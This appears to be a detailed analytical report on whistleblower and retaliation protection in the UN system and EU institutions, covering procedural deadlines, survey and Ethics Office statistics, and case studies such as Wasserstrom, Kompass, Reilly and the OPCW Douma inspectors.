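She has until 1 December to ask the Ethics Office for protection, but only until 31 July to ask management to review the decision itself. The UN's staff rules set this 60-day limit, and she must request the review before she can go to the UNDT. The January policy does not suspend the deadline while the Ethics Office considers her request, so she could lose her right to a hearing if she waits for its answer.

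She applies to the Ethics Office on 2 June. She should easily be able to prove that she cooperated if she kept the invitation to the interview, although she has no copy of what she said. Her claim could fail on whether her testimony contributed to the decision. The three months between them is suspiciously short, but her supervisor could not have punished her for an interview he did not know about. The better OIOS kept the interview confidential, the harder it is for her to show that he knew. Her best evidence might be a remark he made to a colleague, or a change in how he treated her after investigators questioned him.

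The Ethics Office might finish its preliminary review on 2 July, after exactly 30 days. It could then recommend that the Secretary-General suspend the decision while OIOS investigates, but her contract would have expired two days earlier. To keep her job in the meantime, she would have to ask the UNDT in June for an urgent order, while management was still reviewing the decision.

If OIOS takes 120 days, its report arrives on 30 October. The UN must then prove that it would have let her contract lapse anyway, or that nobody meant to punish her. A budget document from January that named her post for cutting would probably be enough. If the budget only required the department to cut one post and her supervisor chose hers in May, the UN would have a much weaker case. It might also cite a poor appraisal, so investigators would need to check whether the supervisor wrote it before or after her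 interview.

Suppose the Ethics Office finds retaliation the same day and recommends a new contract. The head of her department has until 29 November to answer. If the head refuses, the Secretary-General has until 29 December to answer. By then she has gone six months without a salary, even though everyone met their deadlines. If the Secretary-General also refuses, she can challenge that decision before the UNDT.

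Suppose she works for the European Commission on a temporary contract, and the same things happen after an interview with OLAF. She has three months, until 1 September, to complain under Article 90. The Commission then has four months to reply, and if it does not, its silence counts as a refusal. She could therefore have to wait until 1 January to take her case to court. However, under Article 22c, institutions must handle such complaints faster where circumstances warrant, and she can ask the court for urgent measures once she has complained.

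Article 24 would help her more if her supervisor had threatened her than if the Commission had let her contract end. She could ask the Commission to investigate her supervisor's conduct, but not renewing her contract is the Commission's own decision, and she would normally have to challenge it under Article 90.

Her complaint has two weaknesses that a UN claim would not have. The Commission could argue that Article 22a protects people who report, and that she only answered questions. It could also ask why she had not reported the deletion earlier. The same article required her to do so without delay, so claiming protection would draw attention to her own breach of the rules.

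The EU's judges can examine her whole dispute without waiting for an ethics office's recommendation, which is one advantage she has over her UN counterpart. If they annul the decision, the Commission has to reconsider it, but it might still find a lawful reason not to renew her contract.

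## How often retaliation occurs and how often it is found

A finding in the engineer's favour would be unusual. From 2021 to 2025, the UN Ethics Office completed 223 preliminary reviews of requests for protection and determined only 14 times that retaliation had occurred. Staff report retaliation much more often. In a 2017 survey across the UN system, about 1,900 people said they had suffered it in the previous five years.

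### The 2018 review

That survey comes from *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations* (Cronin and Afifi, 2018), a year-long JIU study of 28 organizations. Cronin and Afifi also interviewed more than 400 people, including 17 current and former staff who had reported misconduct or retaliation.

The two inspectors worked with an outside academic expert to draw up 22 indicators of a good written policy, grouped under five criteria, and rated 23 policies against them. No policy fully met all five criteria. The policies did fairly well on the protection they promised, but only the World Intellectual Property Organization's met every indicator on recording, reviewing and investigating complaints. The organizations could contest their ratings, and the inspectors changed 175 of the 506 ratings, nearly always upwards.

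The ratings cover only the written policies, not how organizations apply them. For example, 17 of the 23 policies reverse the burden of proof in retaliation cases, but most oversight offices told the inspectors that they investigated retaliation exactly like any other misconduct. They adjusted their final report only if the ethics office asked. Interviewees in some organizations said their policy included the clause because someone had copied it from another organization's policy.

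### What staff said

The inspectors invited all staff on the organizations' e-mail lists to take the survey in English or French, and 15,865 people replied, about 10% of the 153,098 employees. The response rate ranged from 2.4% at the UN Development Programme to 43.8% at the World Meteorological Organization.

Cronin and Afifi calculated a margin of error of less than one percentage point for the whole system. That assumes a random sample, but these respondents chose to answer. People with a bad experience may have been more eager to reply, or too frightened to reply, and a large sample doesn't correct either bias.

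Of the respondents, 45% said they had witnessed misconduct in the past five years, and 47% of those said they had reported it. The inspectors compared this with a median reporting rate of 59% in an international survey of employees by the Ethics and Compliance Initiative. Job security seems to affect reporting, since senior managers reported 62% of the time and consultants, interns and other non-staff 37%.

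People who had stayed silent could choose several reasons:

| Reason for not reporting misconduct | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| No trust that the organization would take meaningful action | 66% |
| Doubts about confidentiality and protection | 56% |
| The person was senior or influential | 50% |
| Doubts that the system was efficient or effective | 49% |
| Fear of losing their job or harming their career | 41% |
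| Fear of retaliation | 39% |

The most common reason for not reporting was that it seemed pointless, though fear clearly matters too. To speak up, people who gave this reason would need to see that earlier reports had led to something, as well as having better protection. This is why the inspectors recommended that every organization publish an anonymized annual account of its cases and their outcomes.

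These answers come from people deciding whether to volunteer a report. A witness summoned by investigators cannot stay silent so easily, but may have the same doubts when deciding how much to say.

### How many people suffered retaliation

According to Cronin and Afifi, 12.8% of those who had reported misconduct or taken part in an oversight activity said they had suffered retaliation for it. Only 40% of those who said they had suffered retaliation had reported it.

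The 12.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey. The inspectors put the number who reported retaliation at 760. If that is 40% of those who suffered it, about 1,900 people suffered retaliation. If they are 12.8% of a group, that group has about 14,800 people, nearly everyone who answered the survey. Only about 3,400 respondents had reported misconduct. Others had taken part in audits or investigations without reporting anything, but it is unlikely that more than 11,000 had.

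The 12.8% therefore looks like a share of almost all respondents, including many who had never reported misconduct or taken part in an oversight activity. The rate among those who had would then be higher, at about 57% if everyone who took part in an oversight activity had also reported misconduct. The true figure probably lies between 12.8% and 57%, and the published results do not narrow that range much. In the Ethics and Compliance Initiative's survey, the median was 33% for the private sector and 41% for the public sector, so the UN's rate could be higher or lower than either.

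The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Among people with permanent contracts, 17% said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 9% of those on temporary contracts. Permanent staff report misconduct more often, and many have worked for the UN longer, so more of them have been in a situation where retaliation could occur. The difference does not mean that a permanent contract makes retaliation more likely.

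About 1,900 survey respondents described retaliation. This number is more useful than the percentage because it does not depend on who ignored the survey. However, nobody checked the respondents' accounts, and some may have used the word "retaliation" for harm unrelated to a report or an investigation.

### What happened to formal complaints

Over roughly the same period, 2012 to 2016, ethics offices and their equivalents across the UN system received 278 formal complaints of retaliation. They made a prima facie finding in 62 cases, and investigators confirmed retaliation in 20. Another 30 complaints failed at investigation, and the rest were unfinished, withdrawn or untraceable. The organizations made protective arrangements for complainants in only 34 cases.

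Many survey respondents who said they had reported retaliation had told someone other than the office responsible. Nearly half had gone to their immediate supervisor, and only 26% to an ethics office. But 26% of 760 is still almost 200 people, and only a tenth of staff answered the survey. If the respondents were typical, ethics offices should have heard from nearly 2,000 people, seven times the number of formal complaints.

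Self-selection probably explains part of the difference, since people who had suffered retaliation had more reason to answer. Many contacts with an ethics office also never become formal complaints. In 2025 the UN Ethics Office, which serves the Secretariat and some smaller bodies, received 284 enquiries about retaliation but opened only 72 preliminary reviews. Most of the other enquiries were requests for advice.

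The office's figures for the past five years are as follows:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 | 954 |
| Preliminary reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 223 |
| Prima facie findings | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 39 |
| Retaliation determined | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

About 17% of completed reviews led to a prima facie finding. The number of determinations was about 6% of the number of reviews, though the two counts do not cover exactly the same cases because some investigations run into the following year. In 2025 the office received ten investigation reports from OIOS and found retaliation in five. Complainants whose cases are investigated therefore have a reasonable chance of having retaliation confirmed, but most complaints fail before that stage.

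These rates have changed little since the UN reformed its policy in 2017. From 2012 to 2016, the Secretariat received 83 complaints, made 16 prima facie findings (19%) and confirmed six cases (7%), with six more still under investigation. Complaints have increased a great deal, which could be because there is more retaliation, because people have more confidence in the Ethics Office, or because the policy now covers more people.

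### Why so few complaints succeed

One explanation is that most complaints are weak. Some complainants may have had an ordinary dispute with a manager, or may not have engaged in a protected activity. At this stage a complaint needs to show only that the protected activity contributed to the harm, so a failure rate of about 80% could mean that many complainants have misunderstood the policy.

Another possibility is that ethics offices reject good complaints. The inspectors' figures for individual organizations give this some support. From 2012 to 2016, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) found a prima facie case in 10 of the 14 complaints it decided at this stage, while the UN refugee agency did so in 3 of 22. The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, so either FAO received much better complaints or it applied a lower standard. FAO was also one of only two organizations that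 sent retaliation complaints to investigators instead of an ethics office.

Second opinions from the Ethics Panel are a more direct test. In 2025 its Chair, who heads the Secretariat's Ethics Office, reviewed 10 decisions by other organizations' ethics offices and overturned 4. In the previous four years the Chair overturned only 3 of 30. The Alternate Chair, who reviews the Secretariat's own decisions, upheld 17 in 2025 and overturned 2. So ethics offices do make mistakes, though by this measure the Secretariat's made fewer in 2025. The reviews cover only people who asked for one, and an overturned decision means a complaint deserves investigation, which might still find no retaliation.

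Rates would also be low if the people with the strongest cases never applied. A witness whose manager has threatened her may decide that a complaint would provoke him. Among survey respondents who had suffered retaliation and not reported it, 58% feared that reporting would make things worse, and the same share doubted that the organization would protect them. Of those who did report to an ethics office, only 29% were satisfied with how it handled the matter.

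All three explanations are probably true to some extent, but the number of confirmed cases does not show how much each contributes. An organization with very little retaliation and one whose staff are too frightened to complain could both confirm one case a year. Somebody independent would have to re-examine a random sample of complaints, including abandoned ones, to find out how many good complaints an ethics office rejects. An organization would need a survey with a much better response rate to estimate how many people never complain, perhaps using the garbled answers that Boudreau and colleagues tested in Bangladesh.

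### How complainants fare before the tribunals

The tribunals offer a partial check, because their judges do not work for the organization's management. Cronin and Afifi found that ILOAT decided 14 of 21 retaliation-related cases (two-thirds) for the complainant between 2012 and 2016. The UNDT did so in 47% of its cases.

The International Labour Organization received three complaints of retaliation in those five years and made no prima facie finding, yet it lost five of the six retaliation-related cases that its staff took to ILOAT. The International Atomic Energy Agency lost all three of its cases. The inspectors concluded that organizations like these need an independent body to review an ethics office's refusals.

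However, the 66% does not show that two-thirds of rejected complaints were sound. People with weak cases tend to drop out because going to a tribunal takes time and often a lawyer, and an organization that expects to lose may settle. The inspectors also counted every ILOAT case that mentioned retaliation, even as a secondary allegation, so a complainant could have won because her employer broke a rule about contracts, without the judges finding retaliation.

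Selection can also lower complainants' success rate. The UNAT ruled for complainants in only 5 of the 31 appeals they brought, but most people who appeal have already lost once. The tribunals' rulings do show that some complaints were strong enough to win before a judge after the organization had refused to put things right.

### The organizations' reply

The heads of the UN organizations commented on the review in December 2018 through the Chief Executives Board for Coordination. They welcomed its data and many of its recommendations, and several said they were already revising their policies. But most considered the inspectors' best practices "arguable benchmarks" and said some ratings were wrong.

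The inspectors were concerned that only 56.5% of survey respondents fully agreed that they knew where to report misconduct. The organizations reasonably objected that staff do not need to know this in advance, as long as they can look it up easily.

Their sharpest criticism concerned the 17 people who had described their own cases. According to those accounts, retaliation followed in all but one of the cases against a more senior colleague, and over half of the people who reported those cases left or lost their contracts. Three others had reported someone at their own level or below, and all three kept their jobs, though one suffered serious retaliation.

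The organizations said that the review gave significant weight to people whose claims had proved "without merit" after extensive examination. The UN Joint Inspection Unit (2019) replied by letter the following month that every recommendation rested on at least two sources of data and that none depended on the 17 cases. It also denied having told the organizations who the 17 people were.

Both sides have a point. The 17 cases cannot show how common retaliation is, because the inspectors had found many of these people through ethics offices, others had volunteered, and nobody could check their stories without revealing their names. But the organizations could have judged that these people's claims lacked merit only if they knew, or thought they knew, who had spoken to the inspectors. Since ethics offices had passed on the invitation to their own clients, some may have been able to guess. The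 comment could therefore have worried people who had relied on the inspectors' promise of confidentiality.

### Disagreement that the rules do not protect

About four of the 17 cases began as disagreements over policy or procedure. The people involved all said they had suffered severe retaliation, including harassment, blacklisting and forced resignation. Most of the cases eventually reached member states or the press.

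Most ethics offices make no prima facie finding on complaints of retaliation for disagreement, because disagreement is not a protected activity. Some of the complaints that look weak in the statistics may involve real retaliation of this kind, which the policy does not cover.

Staff seem aware of the risk. Exactly half of the survey's respondents agreed, at least partly, that they could respectfully disagree with a decision without fear of retaliation. The figure was 56% among men and about 44% among women.

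Cronin and Afifi thought very little could be done to protect people who are punished for disagreeing. They recommended forums where staff could express dissent, and training for managers. The organizations pointed out that it was unclear whether protection should extend to concerns that fall short of wrongdoing, and that the review had not fully dealt with the problem. The UN Joint Inspection Unit replied only that the passage was meant to explain why managers needed training. Neither side proposed a rule to protect staff who disagree.

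## Cases of staff who spoke and what happened to them

Staff who accuse senior colleagues in an international organization rarely get a final ruling on whether anyone retaliated against them. James Wasserstrom's dispute with the UN lasted seven years and ended without such a ruling.

### Two rulings that did not survive an appeal

Wasserstrom headed the office that oversaw publicly owned companies for the UN mission in Kosovo. An article archived by News Sniffer traces his troubles to 2006, when he raised objections involving Kosovo's energy minister. He later alleged corruption inside the mission. In 2007 the mission closed his office, and UN police stopped him at the border and searched his home.

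Wasserstrom complained to the Ethics Office, which found a credible case of retaliation and referred it to OIOS. According to the UN Dispute Tribunal's *Wasserstrom v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2010), OIOS concluded that there had been no retaliation, and the director of the Ethics Office adopted that conclusion.

Wasserstrom argued that the OIOS report had serious flaws, and in June 2012 the UNDT ruled for him. According to the United Nations' official summary, *UNDT/2012/092, Wasserstrom*, the report and its annexes left questions open, so any reasonable reviewer would have read the annexes. The Ethics Office had neither read them nor asked OIOS for clarification. The judge held the UN liable for these failures and later awarded Wasserstrom $65,000.

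The UN appealed. Wasserstrom told reporters that the appeal showed that the Secretary-General "not only condones retaliation, but also engages in it himself", according to The Jakarta Post (2013). The Secretary-General's office declined to comment on the case.

In June 2014 the UNAT reversed the finding of liability. According to the United Nations summary, whether judges can review a decision depends on its nature, the legal framework behind it and its consequences. The UNAT treated the Ethics Office's finding as only a recommendation, so it did not need to decide whether the office should have read the annexes.

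Ai Loan Nguyen-Kropp and Florin Postica were investigators inside OIOS. They reported that their supervisor, an acting director, had tampered with evidence, and OIOS then investigated them. An outside panel looked into their claim of retaliation. In May 2011 the Ethics Office decided that they had not established retaliation. It also refused to give them the panel's report, or even reasonably specific information about the panel's findings on each allegation (UN Dispute Tribunal, 2015).

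They did much better before the UNDT in December 2013. In *UNDT/2013/176, Nguyen-Kropp and Postica*, the judge found that it was "manifestly unreasonable" to suspect them of misconduct and that their report of tampering was a protected activity. According to Human Rights Voices, he also said that the supervisor had admitted altering and withholding evidence. He awarded them damages.

The UNAT vacated that judgment in 2015. It held that opening an investigation is only a preliminary step, so staff cannot challenge it by itself. Investigations would stall if every subject could challenge the first letter in court. But an investigation can damage someone's career even if it ends without charges, so opening one may be enough for a manager to frighten a witness.

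### An agency that the Ethics Office could not investigate

Artjon Shkurtaj worked for the UN Development Programme (UNDP) in North Korea on two short contracts between January 2005 and September 2006. He told The Washington Times (2007) that he had found counterfeit dollars in the office safe. He also objected to paying local salaries and expenses in hard currency, which he said broke UN rules, and was told "not to rock the boat". He said he went to the UN's head of management and to the US government after his superiors failed to act.

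UNDP moved him to its headquarters in New York on further short contracts. The last one ended in March 2007, according to the UN Appeals Tribunal (2011), and he contacted the Ethics Office that June. UNDP denied firing him over his criticisms and said it had simply not renewed his contract.

The Ethics Office could not test that explanation because UNDP, which has its own executive board, was outside its jurisdiction. The office's director wrote to the head of UNDP that the evidence would have supported a case if he had had jurisdiction. According to a news report reposted by North Korean Economy Watch, UNDP would not let him investigate.

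UNDP appointed an outside panel instead. The panel found no retaliation, but it criticized Shkurtaj without giving him a proper chance to answer. The Ethics Office recommended that UNDP pay him 14 months' salary for this failure, but UNDP did not act on the recommendation.

In 2010 the UNDT ordered UNDP to pay the 14 months' salary, plus $5,000 for failing to consider the recommendation. In 2011 the UNAT, which thought the larger sum excessive, cut it to six months' salary. Both tribunals accepted that there had been no retaliation, so the payment, which came four years after his complaint, compensated him for how UNDP had examined it.

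The UN closed the gap in jurisdiction fairly quickly, in late 2007, when the Secretary-General required each separately administered body to set up an ethics office or use the Secretariat's. Shkurtaj's case still shows why an organization should settle jurisdiction before anyone complains. Once someone does, the body under suspicion has a strong reason to prefer a reviewer it picks itself.

### Telling a government, a parliament or the press

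In 2014 Anders Kompass, director of operations at the UN human rights office in Geneva, gave French authorities a confidential internal report in which children described sexual abuse by French soldiers in the Central African Republic. The soldiers were serving as peacekeepers but were not under UN command, so France was the state that could prosecute them.

The UN suspended him in April 2015. Its officials said he had breached policy by not removing the children's names. This was a serious objection, because a leak could have endangered the children. Within a month the UNDT ordered his reinstatement, but OIOS kept investigating him.

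By then the case had become a public scandal, and the Secretary-General appointed an independent panel of three, which reported in December 2015. Its report, *Taking Action on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse by Peacekeepers* (Deschamps, Jallow and Sooka, 2015), called failures to care for victims or hold perpetrators to account a further betrayal of trust. According to NDTV (2015), the panel found that Kompass had not exceeded his authority and that the head of OIOS had failed in her duty to review the facts carefully before opening an investigation. It cleared several other senior officials of abusing their office.

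The panel noted that until May 2015 the UN had taken no steps to find the children or assess their safety. This weakens the UN's argument that it was disciplining Kompass for the children's sake.

OIOS closed the case in January 2016. It wrote to him that the evidence "does not substantiate the reported misconduct", IBTimes UK reported. He resigned that year, blaming the lack of consequences for the officials involved, even though the formal outcome was about as good as a staff member could hope for. He had advantages that most staff lack, including senior rank and a case that governments and newspapers followed closely.

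Emma Reilly worked at the same office in a much more junior post. In February 2013 she objected to the office's practice of telling China whether particular activists would attend sessions of the Human Rights Council. She thought this exposed the activists, including Uyghur dissidents, to reprisals.

A UN spokesman later denied that the office had handed names to China. He said it had only confirmed people's accreditation, had stopped doing so in 2015 and had never put an activist at risk. Scoop's *Whistleblower Rejects UN Denial That It Handed Names Of Dissidents To China* reports the response of the whistleblower's supporters, who call "confirmation" a euphemism because China did not otherwise know who would attend. Both sides agree that the office answered questions about named people. They disagree mainly about how much its answers revealed.

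Reilly had official support for a time. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Open Letter to UN Secretary General* quotes a finding that her 2013 disclosure "was a protected activity and remains so today", and that she had faced constant retaliation since then. She later lost her protected status. She took her claims of harassment and retaliation to the UNDT, which ruled in 2021, and then to the UNAT, which ruled in 2022.

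By then the UN had dismissed her in a letter dated 9 November 2021, almost nine years after her first report. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023) upheld the dismissal. Her later conduct, rather than the 2013 report, counted against her. She had contacted member states, the EU and the media without permission, and had accused UN officials of grave crimes, including complicity in genocide. According to a United Nations summary, these facts were undisputed, so the remaining questions were whether the retaliation policy justified her contacts and whether they amounted to misconduct.

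She filed three appeals. At the end of its March 2025 session, the UN Appeals Tribunal had dismissed one and was still deliberating on the other two, according to its *Outcome of Judgments rendered by the United Nations Appeals Tribunal* (2025).

Kompass and Reilly both gave information to governments. Kompass sent one report, as part of his job, to the authorities who could prosecute, while Reilly campaigned publicly against her employer after what she saw as years of failure by the internal channels. Under the UN's conditions for outside disclosure, an employee whose original report was protected can still lose her job over how she follows it up.

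In December 1998 Paul van Buitenen, an assistant auditor at the European Commission, gave members of the European Parliament a file on suspected fraud and favouritism in the Commission. The Commission suspended him on half pay for the disclosure. The following March, a committee of independent experts reported serious failures of responsibility at the top and the entire Commission resigned, but van Buitenen still received a reprimand.

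His disclosure probably achieved more than any other described here. The EU created OLAF within months, and in 2004 it amended the Staff Regulations to require staff to report wrongdoing and to protect those who do. But Article 22b of the Regulations would not cover a disclosure like his to ordinary members of the Parliament.

### The Douma inspectors

More than 40 people died in the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018, during a government offensive against the rebels who held it. The United States, the United Kingdom and France blamed the deaths on a chemical attack by the government and bombed Syria a week later. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, sent a fact-finding mission to establish whether anyone had used them. The mission was not allowed to say who was responsible.

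Two OPCW inspectors disputed the mission's conclusions. Most of the detailed accounts come from people firmly on one side of the dispute. Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria claim employment tribunal’s ruling proves them* (2026) is by a long-standing critic of the inspectors. Whelan (2026) is by one of the inspectors, the chemist Brendan Whelan, and Maté's *‘Highly Protected’* (2026) argues his case. These accounts agree on more of the chronology than their tone suggests.

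Whelan was the main author of the mission's first draft, though he worked from Damascus and did not go to Douma. In June 2018 he and his colleagues consulted German military toxicologists, who thought that the victims' rapid foaming at the mouth and the piles of bodies in the middle of two rooms did not fit chlorine poisoning. The draft included their opinion.

The original draft ran to more than 100 pages. The OPCW published a 34-page interim report that summer and held back the rest for further analysis. According to Maté, senior officials first tried to issue a doctored version, but Whelan discovered it and stopped them. Al-Bab reports that, according to the OPCW, Whelan and the other drafters confirmed in writing that they agreed with the published text. Both accounts could be true if Whelan blocked one version and accepted the next.

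The final report came out on 1 March 2019, after Whelan's contract had expired. It found reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical as a weapon, and that the chemical was probably chlorine. It did not mention the German toxicologists. Whelan also objected that it left out a comparison showing that some chlorinated chemicals in the samples were at levels normal in the environment.

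The other inspector, Ian Henderson, had studied two gas cylinders found at the scene. He thought they had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft. The OPCW's Director-General, Fernando Arias, said the report omitted this study because it "pointed at possible attribution", which was outside the mission's mandate, SABC News reported. The OPCW told Henderson to give the study to a new team whose job was to identify perpetrators. Someone leaked the study in May 2019, and the OPCW suspended Henderson and had him escorted from the building shortly before his contract ended.

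Whelan had meanwhile tried to raise his concerns privately. He wrote to Arias in March and April 2019 and asked for a meeting. Arias replied in June and reminded him of his secrecy agreement. In August Whelan e-mailed two former colleagues who had been with him in Germany. They forwarded the message to Arias's chief of cabinet, who answered that the Director-General's instructions were "to not engage with this person". The same day, according to Whelan, the OPCW told him that he was a suspect in the leak.

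In October he took his documents to a sympathetic panel in Brussels organized by the Courage Foundation, a group close to WikiLeaks. In its statement, Courage Foundation's *Analytical Points* (2019), the panel complained that many of the Douma inspectors had played no part in the final report and had not known its contents until it appeared. WikiLeaks then published a series of internal documents.

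The OPCW's inquiry interviewed 29 witnesses. Henderson declined to take part, and Whelan responded with questions about procedure and scope. The resulting report, OPCW (2020), called them Inspectors A and B and found that both had deliberately broken the confidentiality rules. The investigators did not find enough evidence that Whelan had leaked Henderson's study. Arias told member states that the two were not whistleblowers but people who "could not accept that their views were not backed by evidence". He barred Whelan from ever working for the OPCW again.

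Whelan challenged the sanction at ILOAT and won in late 2025, nearly six years later. The tribunal ordered the OPCW to withdraw its decision and pay him €20,000; he had first sought €350,000. It ruled on the disciplinary procedure, not on what happened in Douma, so his supporters are wrong to treat the judgment as proof that there was no chemical attack.

The case brought out one useful document, in which the OPCW complained to the tribunal that Whelan's letters to Arias contained toxicology information that "was not included in the Final Report". This confirms that the OPCW left the information out, which Maté calls an admission of censorship, but it does not show that the OPCW did so to protect a conclusion it had already reached. The same passage shows that the OPCW had held Whelan's private letters to its own Director-General against him.

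The official evidence on the chemistry is against the two inspectors. In 2023, after investigating for nearly two years, the OPCW's second team concluded that at least one Syrian military helicopter had dropped the cylinders, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack* reported. A toxicologist the team consulted considered the symptoms broadly consistent with very high concentrations of chlorine. Maté objects that the toxicologist assessed only selected witnesses' accounts and did not address the foaming visible in videos.

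Whelan's complaint about the report may have been fair even if he was wrong about Douma. Governments had gone to war over the question, and readers needed to know that experts consulted by the OPCW had doubted the chlorine explanation. The OPCW could have published their opinion and explained why it reached a different conclusion. But its rules provided no obvious way to do this, and they forbade staff to discuss their work even with colleagues who did not need to know about it, so an inspector who lost the internal argument had to either accept the result or break the rules.

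### Technical disputes at WHO and ITER

A similar dispute at the World Health Organization (WHO) reached ILOAT earlier in 2025. Francesco Zambon, a WHO official in Venice, coordinated a report on Italy's first response to COVID-19. WHO put it online in May 2020 and withdrew it within 24 hours, saying it contained inaccuracies. Zambon said a senior colleague had pressed him to change a passage about the age of Italy's pandemic plan. He later complained that WHO had demoted and isolated him.

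WHO did not recognize Dr Zambon as a whistleblower, although its own appeals board thought he was most likely entitled to protection as one. On 6 February 2025 ILOAT dismissed his claims of retaliation. It awarded him 15,000 Swiss francs on a narrow ground, according to the Whistleblowing International Network's *Public Statement on ILOAT Judgement in the case of Dr Franscesco Zambon*, which criticizes the ruling. The network and its partners had submitted a brief in the case, the first that ILOAT had accepted from civil society groups.

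Zambon alleged something closer to misconduct than Whelan did, because he said that someone had asked him to misstate a fact. In both cases, though, outsiders first saw an organization remove technical material and give a scientific reason for it. Judges who review employment decisions are poorly placed to tell a sound editorial correction from a cover-up.

The dispute at ITER, the international project to build an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, was over what the organization told the public. Michel Claessens, its head of communication from 2011 to 2015, described his concerns about hype and research integrity in an interview with Fahy (2025). In *ITER*, a report addressed to OLAF, the European Commission and others, Claessens (2021) alleges that the organization was "silencing or firing" employees who spoke openly about problems with the reactor. He based the report on public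 information and conversations with staff, including several heads of department.

Some of the problems were real. In early 2022 the French nuclear regulator refused to let welding of the reactor vessel begin. According to Fusion for Energy's *Addressing ITER's great challenges*, Pietro Barabaschi, who became ITER's Director-General later that year, told members of the European Parliament about poor-quality components, an overoptimistic schedule that had demoralized staff, and a loss of trust with the regulator.

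His account supports what Claessens said about the state of the project, but it is not evidence that managers punished people for talking about it. That allegation rests on Claessens's own report rather than on a judgment. Still, if staff could have safely said that the schedule was unachievable, the organization would probably have admitted it sooner.

### Cases where protection partly worked

The case of Fosse, a staff member at a body under the UN Environment Programme, closely resembles that of the engineer who answers questions about her supervisor. Fosse cooperated with a panel investigating alleged misconduct by the body's executive secretary. On 7 June 2019 she complained that the executive secretary had retaliated against her for cooperating. On 27 August the Ethics Office found a prima facie case on some of her allegations and referred them to OIOS (UN Dispute Tribunal, 2021).

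That took under twelve weeks, in a case against the head of her organization. It shows that the policy can work for a witness as well as for someone who volunteers a report. The rest took longer. The UNDT ruled for her, at least in part, in October 2021, more than two years after her complaint. The United Nations summary suggests that the decision depended on whether procedural errors had affected the outcome.

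The clearest finding of retaliation came in 2025, in a case from the UN's pension fund. On 13 March 2020 a group of senior investment staff complained to the Secretary-General about the official who ran the fund's investments. They described a "toxic culture", and their complaint led OIOS's auditors to do a second review, according to the UN Dispute Tribunal (2025). One of the group, a senior investment officer, later lost his job. The tribunal ruled that the UN had dismissed him unlawfully and in retaliation for protected whistleblowing, according to a summary of the judgment in XUNICEF News and Views (2025), a blog by former UNICEF staff.

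The group was not neutral. Another judgment, from the UN Dispute Tribunal (2025), quotes an e-mail describing an early submission as the first of many steps to save the fund from a megalomaniac. A colleague of the e-mail's writer called the group "the Magnificent 7". People who report a manager often dislike him, but dislike alone does not make their report unfounded.

The UN dismissed Ernest Hunt, another former employee of the fund, for harassment, for giving confidential and commercially sensitive information to the media, and for unauthorized outside activities. The UN Appeals Tribunal (2025) upheld his dismissal in June 2025. As in Reilly's case, going to the media gave the UN a separate ground for discipline.

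Partial wins also occur outside the UN system. In January 2026 the BIS Administrative Tribunal (2026), which hears staff cases at the Bank for International Settlements, decided a claim over harassment, retaliation and a fixed-term contract that the bank had not renewed. The employee won part of the case and some legal costs.

### How the cases compare

| Person | Accused or criticized | Type of dispute | Result at a tribunal |
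|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstrom | Senior mission officials | Misconduct | Won; lost on appeal because judges could not review the finding |
| Nguyen-Kropp and Postica | Their acting director | Misconduct | Won; lost on appeal because judges could not review the investigation |
| Shkurtaj | Country office management | Misconduct | Six months' pay and $5,000, but no finding of retaliation |
| Kompass | Foreign soldiers | Misconduct | Reinstated within a month |
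| Reilly | Her office's management | Policy and alleged misconduct | Dismissal upheld; at least one appeal lost |
| Van Buitenen | European commissioners | Misconduct | None |
| Whelan | OPCW management | Technical | Sanction withdrawn and €20,000, on procedure |
| Zambon | A senior colleague | Technical and alleged misconduct | 15,000 Swiss francs, but no finding of retaliation |
| Claessens | ITER management | Technical and public claims | None |
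| Fosse | Head of her organization | Misconduct | Won at least in part |
| Pension fund officer | Head of investments | Misconduct | Dismissal found unlawful and retaliatory |

Almost everyone in the table had accused someone more senior. Kompass, the main exception, reported soldiers who did not work for the UN, and he obtained the fastest remedy. His own superiors still pursued him, because his disclosure drew attention to what they had not done.

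Temporary contracts made it easier for organizations to part with staff who had spoken out. UNDP did not have to justify dismissing Shkurtaj, because it could say that his contract had run out. The OPCW did not have to dismiss Whelan or Henderson either. By contrast, when the UN wanted to remove Reilly, it had to bring disciplinary charges and defend them before a judge. Reilly lost the case, but the UN had to state its reasons on the record.

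The technical disputes produced the weakest remedies. Neither Whelan nor Zambon got a ruling on whether his organization was right to omit material, and the sums they received would not deter a large organization from doing it again. An employment tribunal could hardly have done more, since it lacks the expertise and mandate to settle scientific questions. Someone else would have to examine the science while it still mattered, which in Whelan's case meant 2018 or 2019 rather than 2025.

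These cases are not a representative sample. They are known because somebody sued, leaked documents or talked to a journalist, and people with quieter disputes rarely do any of these things. No judgment results when the Ethics Office moves a frightened witness to a safer post and her career continues, or when a witness who saw what happened to a colleague tells investigators that she remembers nothing.

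## Pressure from national governments on international staff

Most of the harm in these cases came from the staff member's own employer, which a tribunal could at least order to pay compensation. National governments can punish international staff in ways that no ethics office or staff tribunal can reverse. The main legal defence against such punishment is functional immunity, which leaves much of a person's life unprotected.

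### What functional immunity covers

Section 18 of the UN General Assembly's *Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations* (1946) gives UN officials immunity from legal process for what they say, write and do in their official capacity. A government could not prosecute the engineer from the earlier examples for telling OIOS why her supervisor deleted a test result, but it could prosecute her for a private act such as shoplifting. Section 18 also exempts officials from tax on their UN salaries and from national service, and exempts them and their dependants from immigration restrictions.

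Section 22 covers "experts on missions", such as weapons inspectors and human rights rapporteurs, who do a particular job for the UN without joining its staff. They have immunity from arrest and detention as well as immunity for their official words and acts, and governments may not seize their papers. An outside expert on a short assignment is therefore better protected from arrest than most permanent officials.

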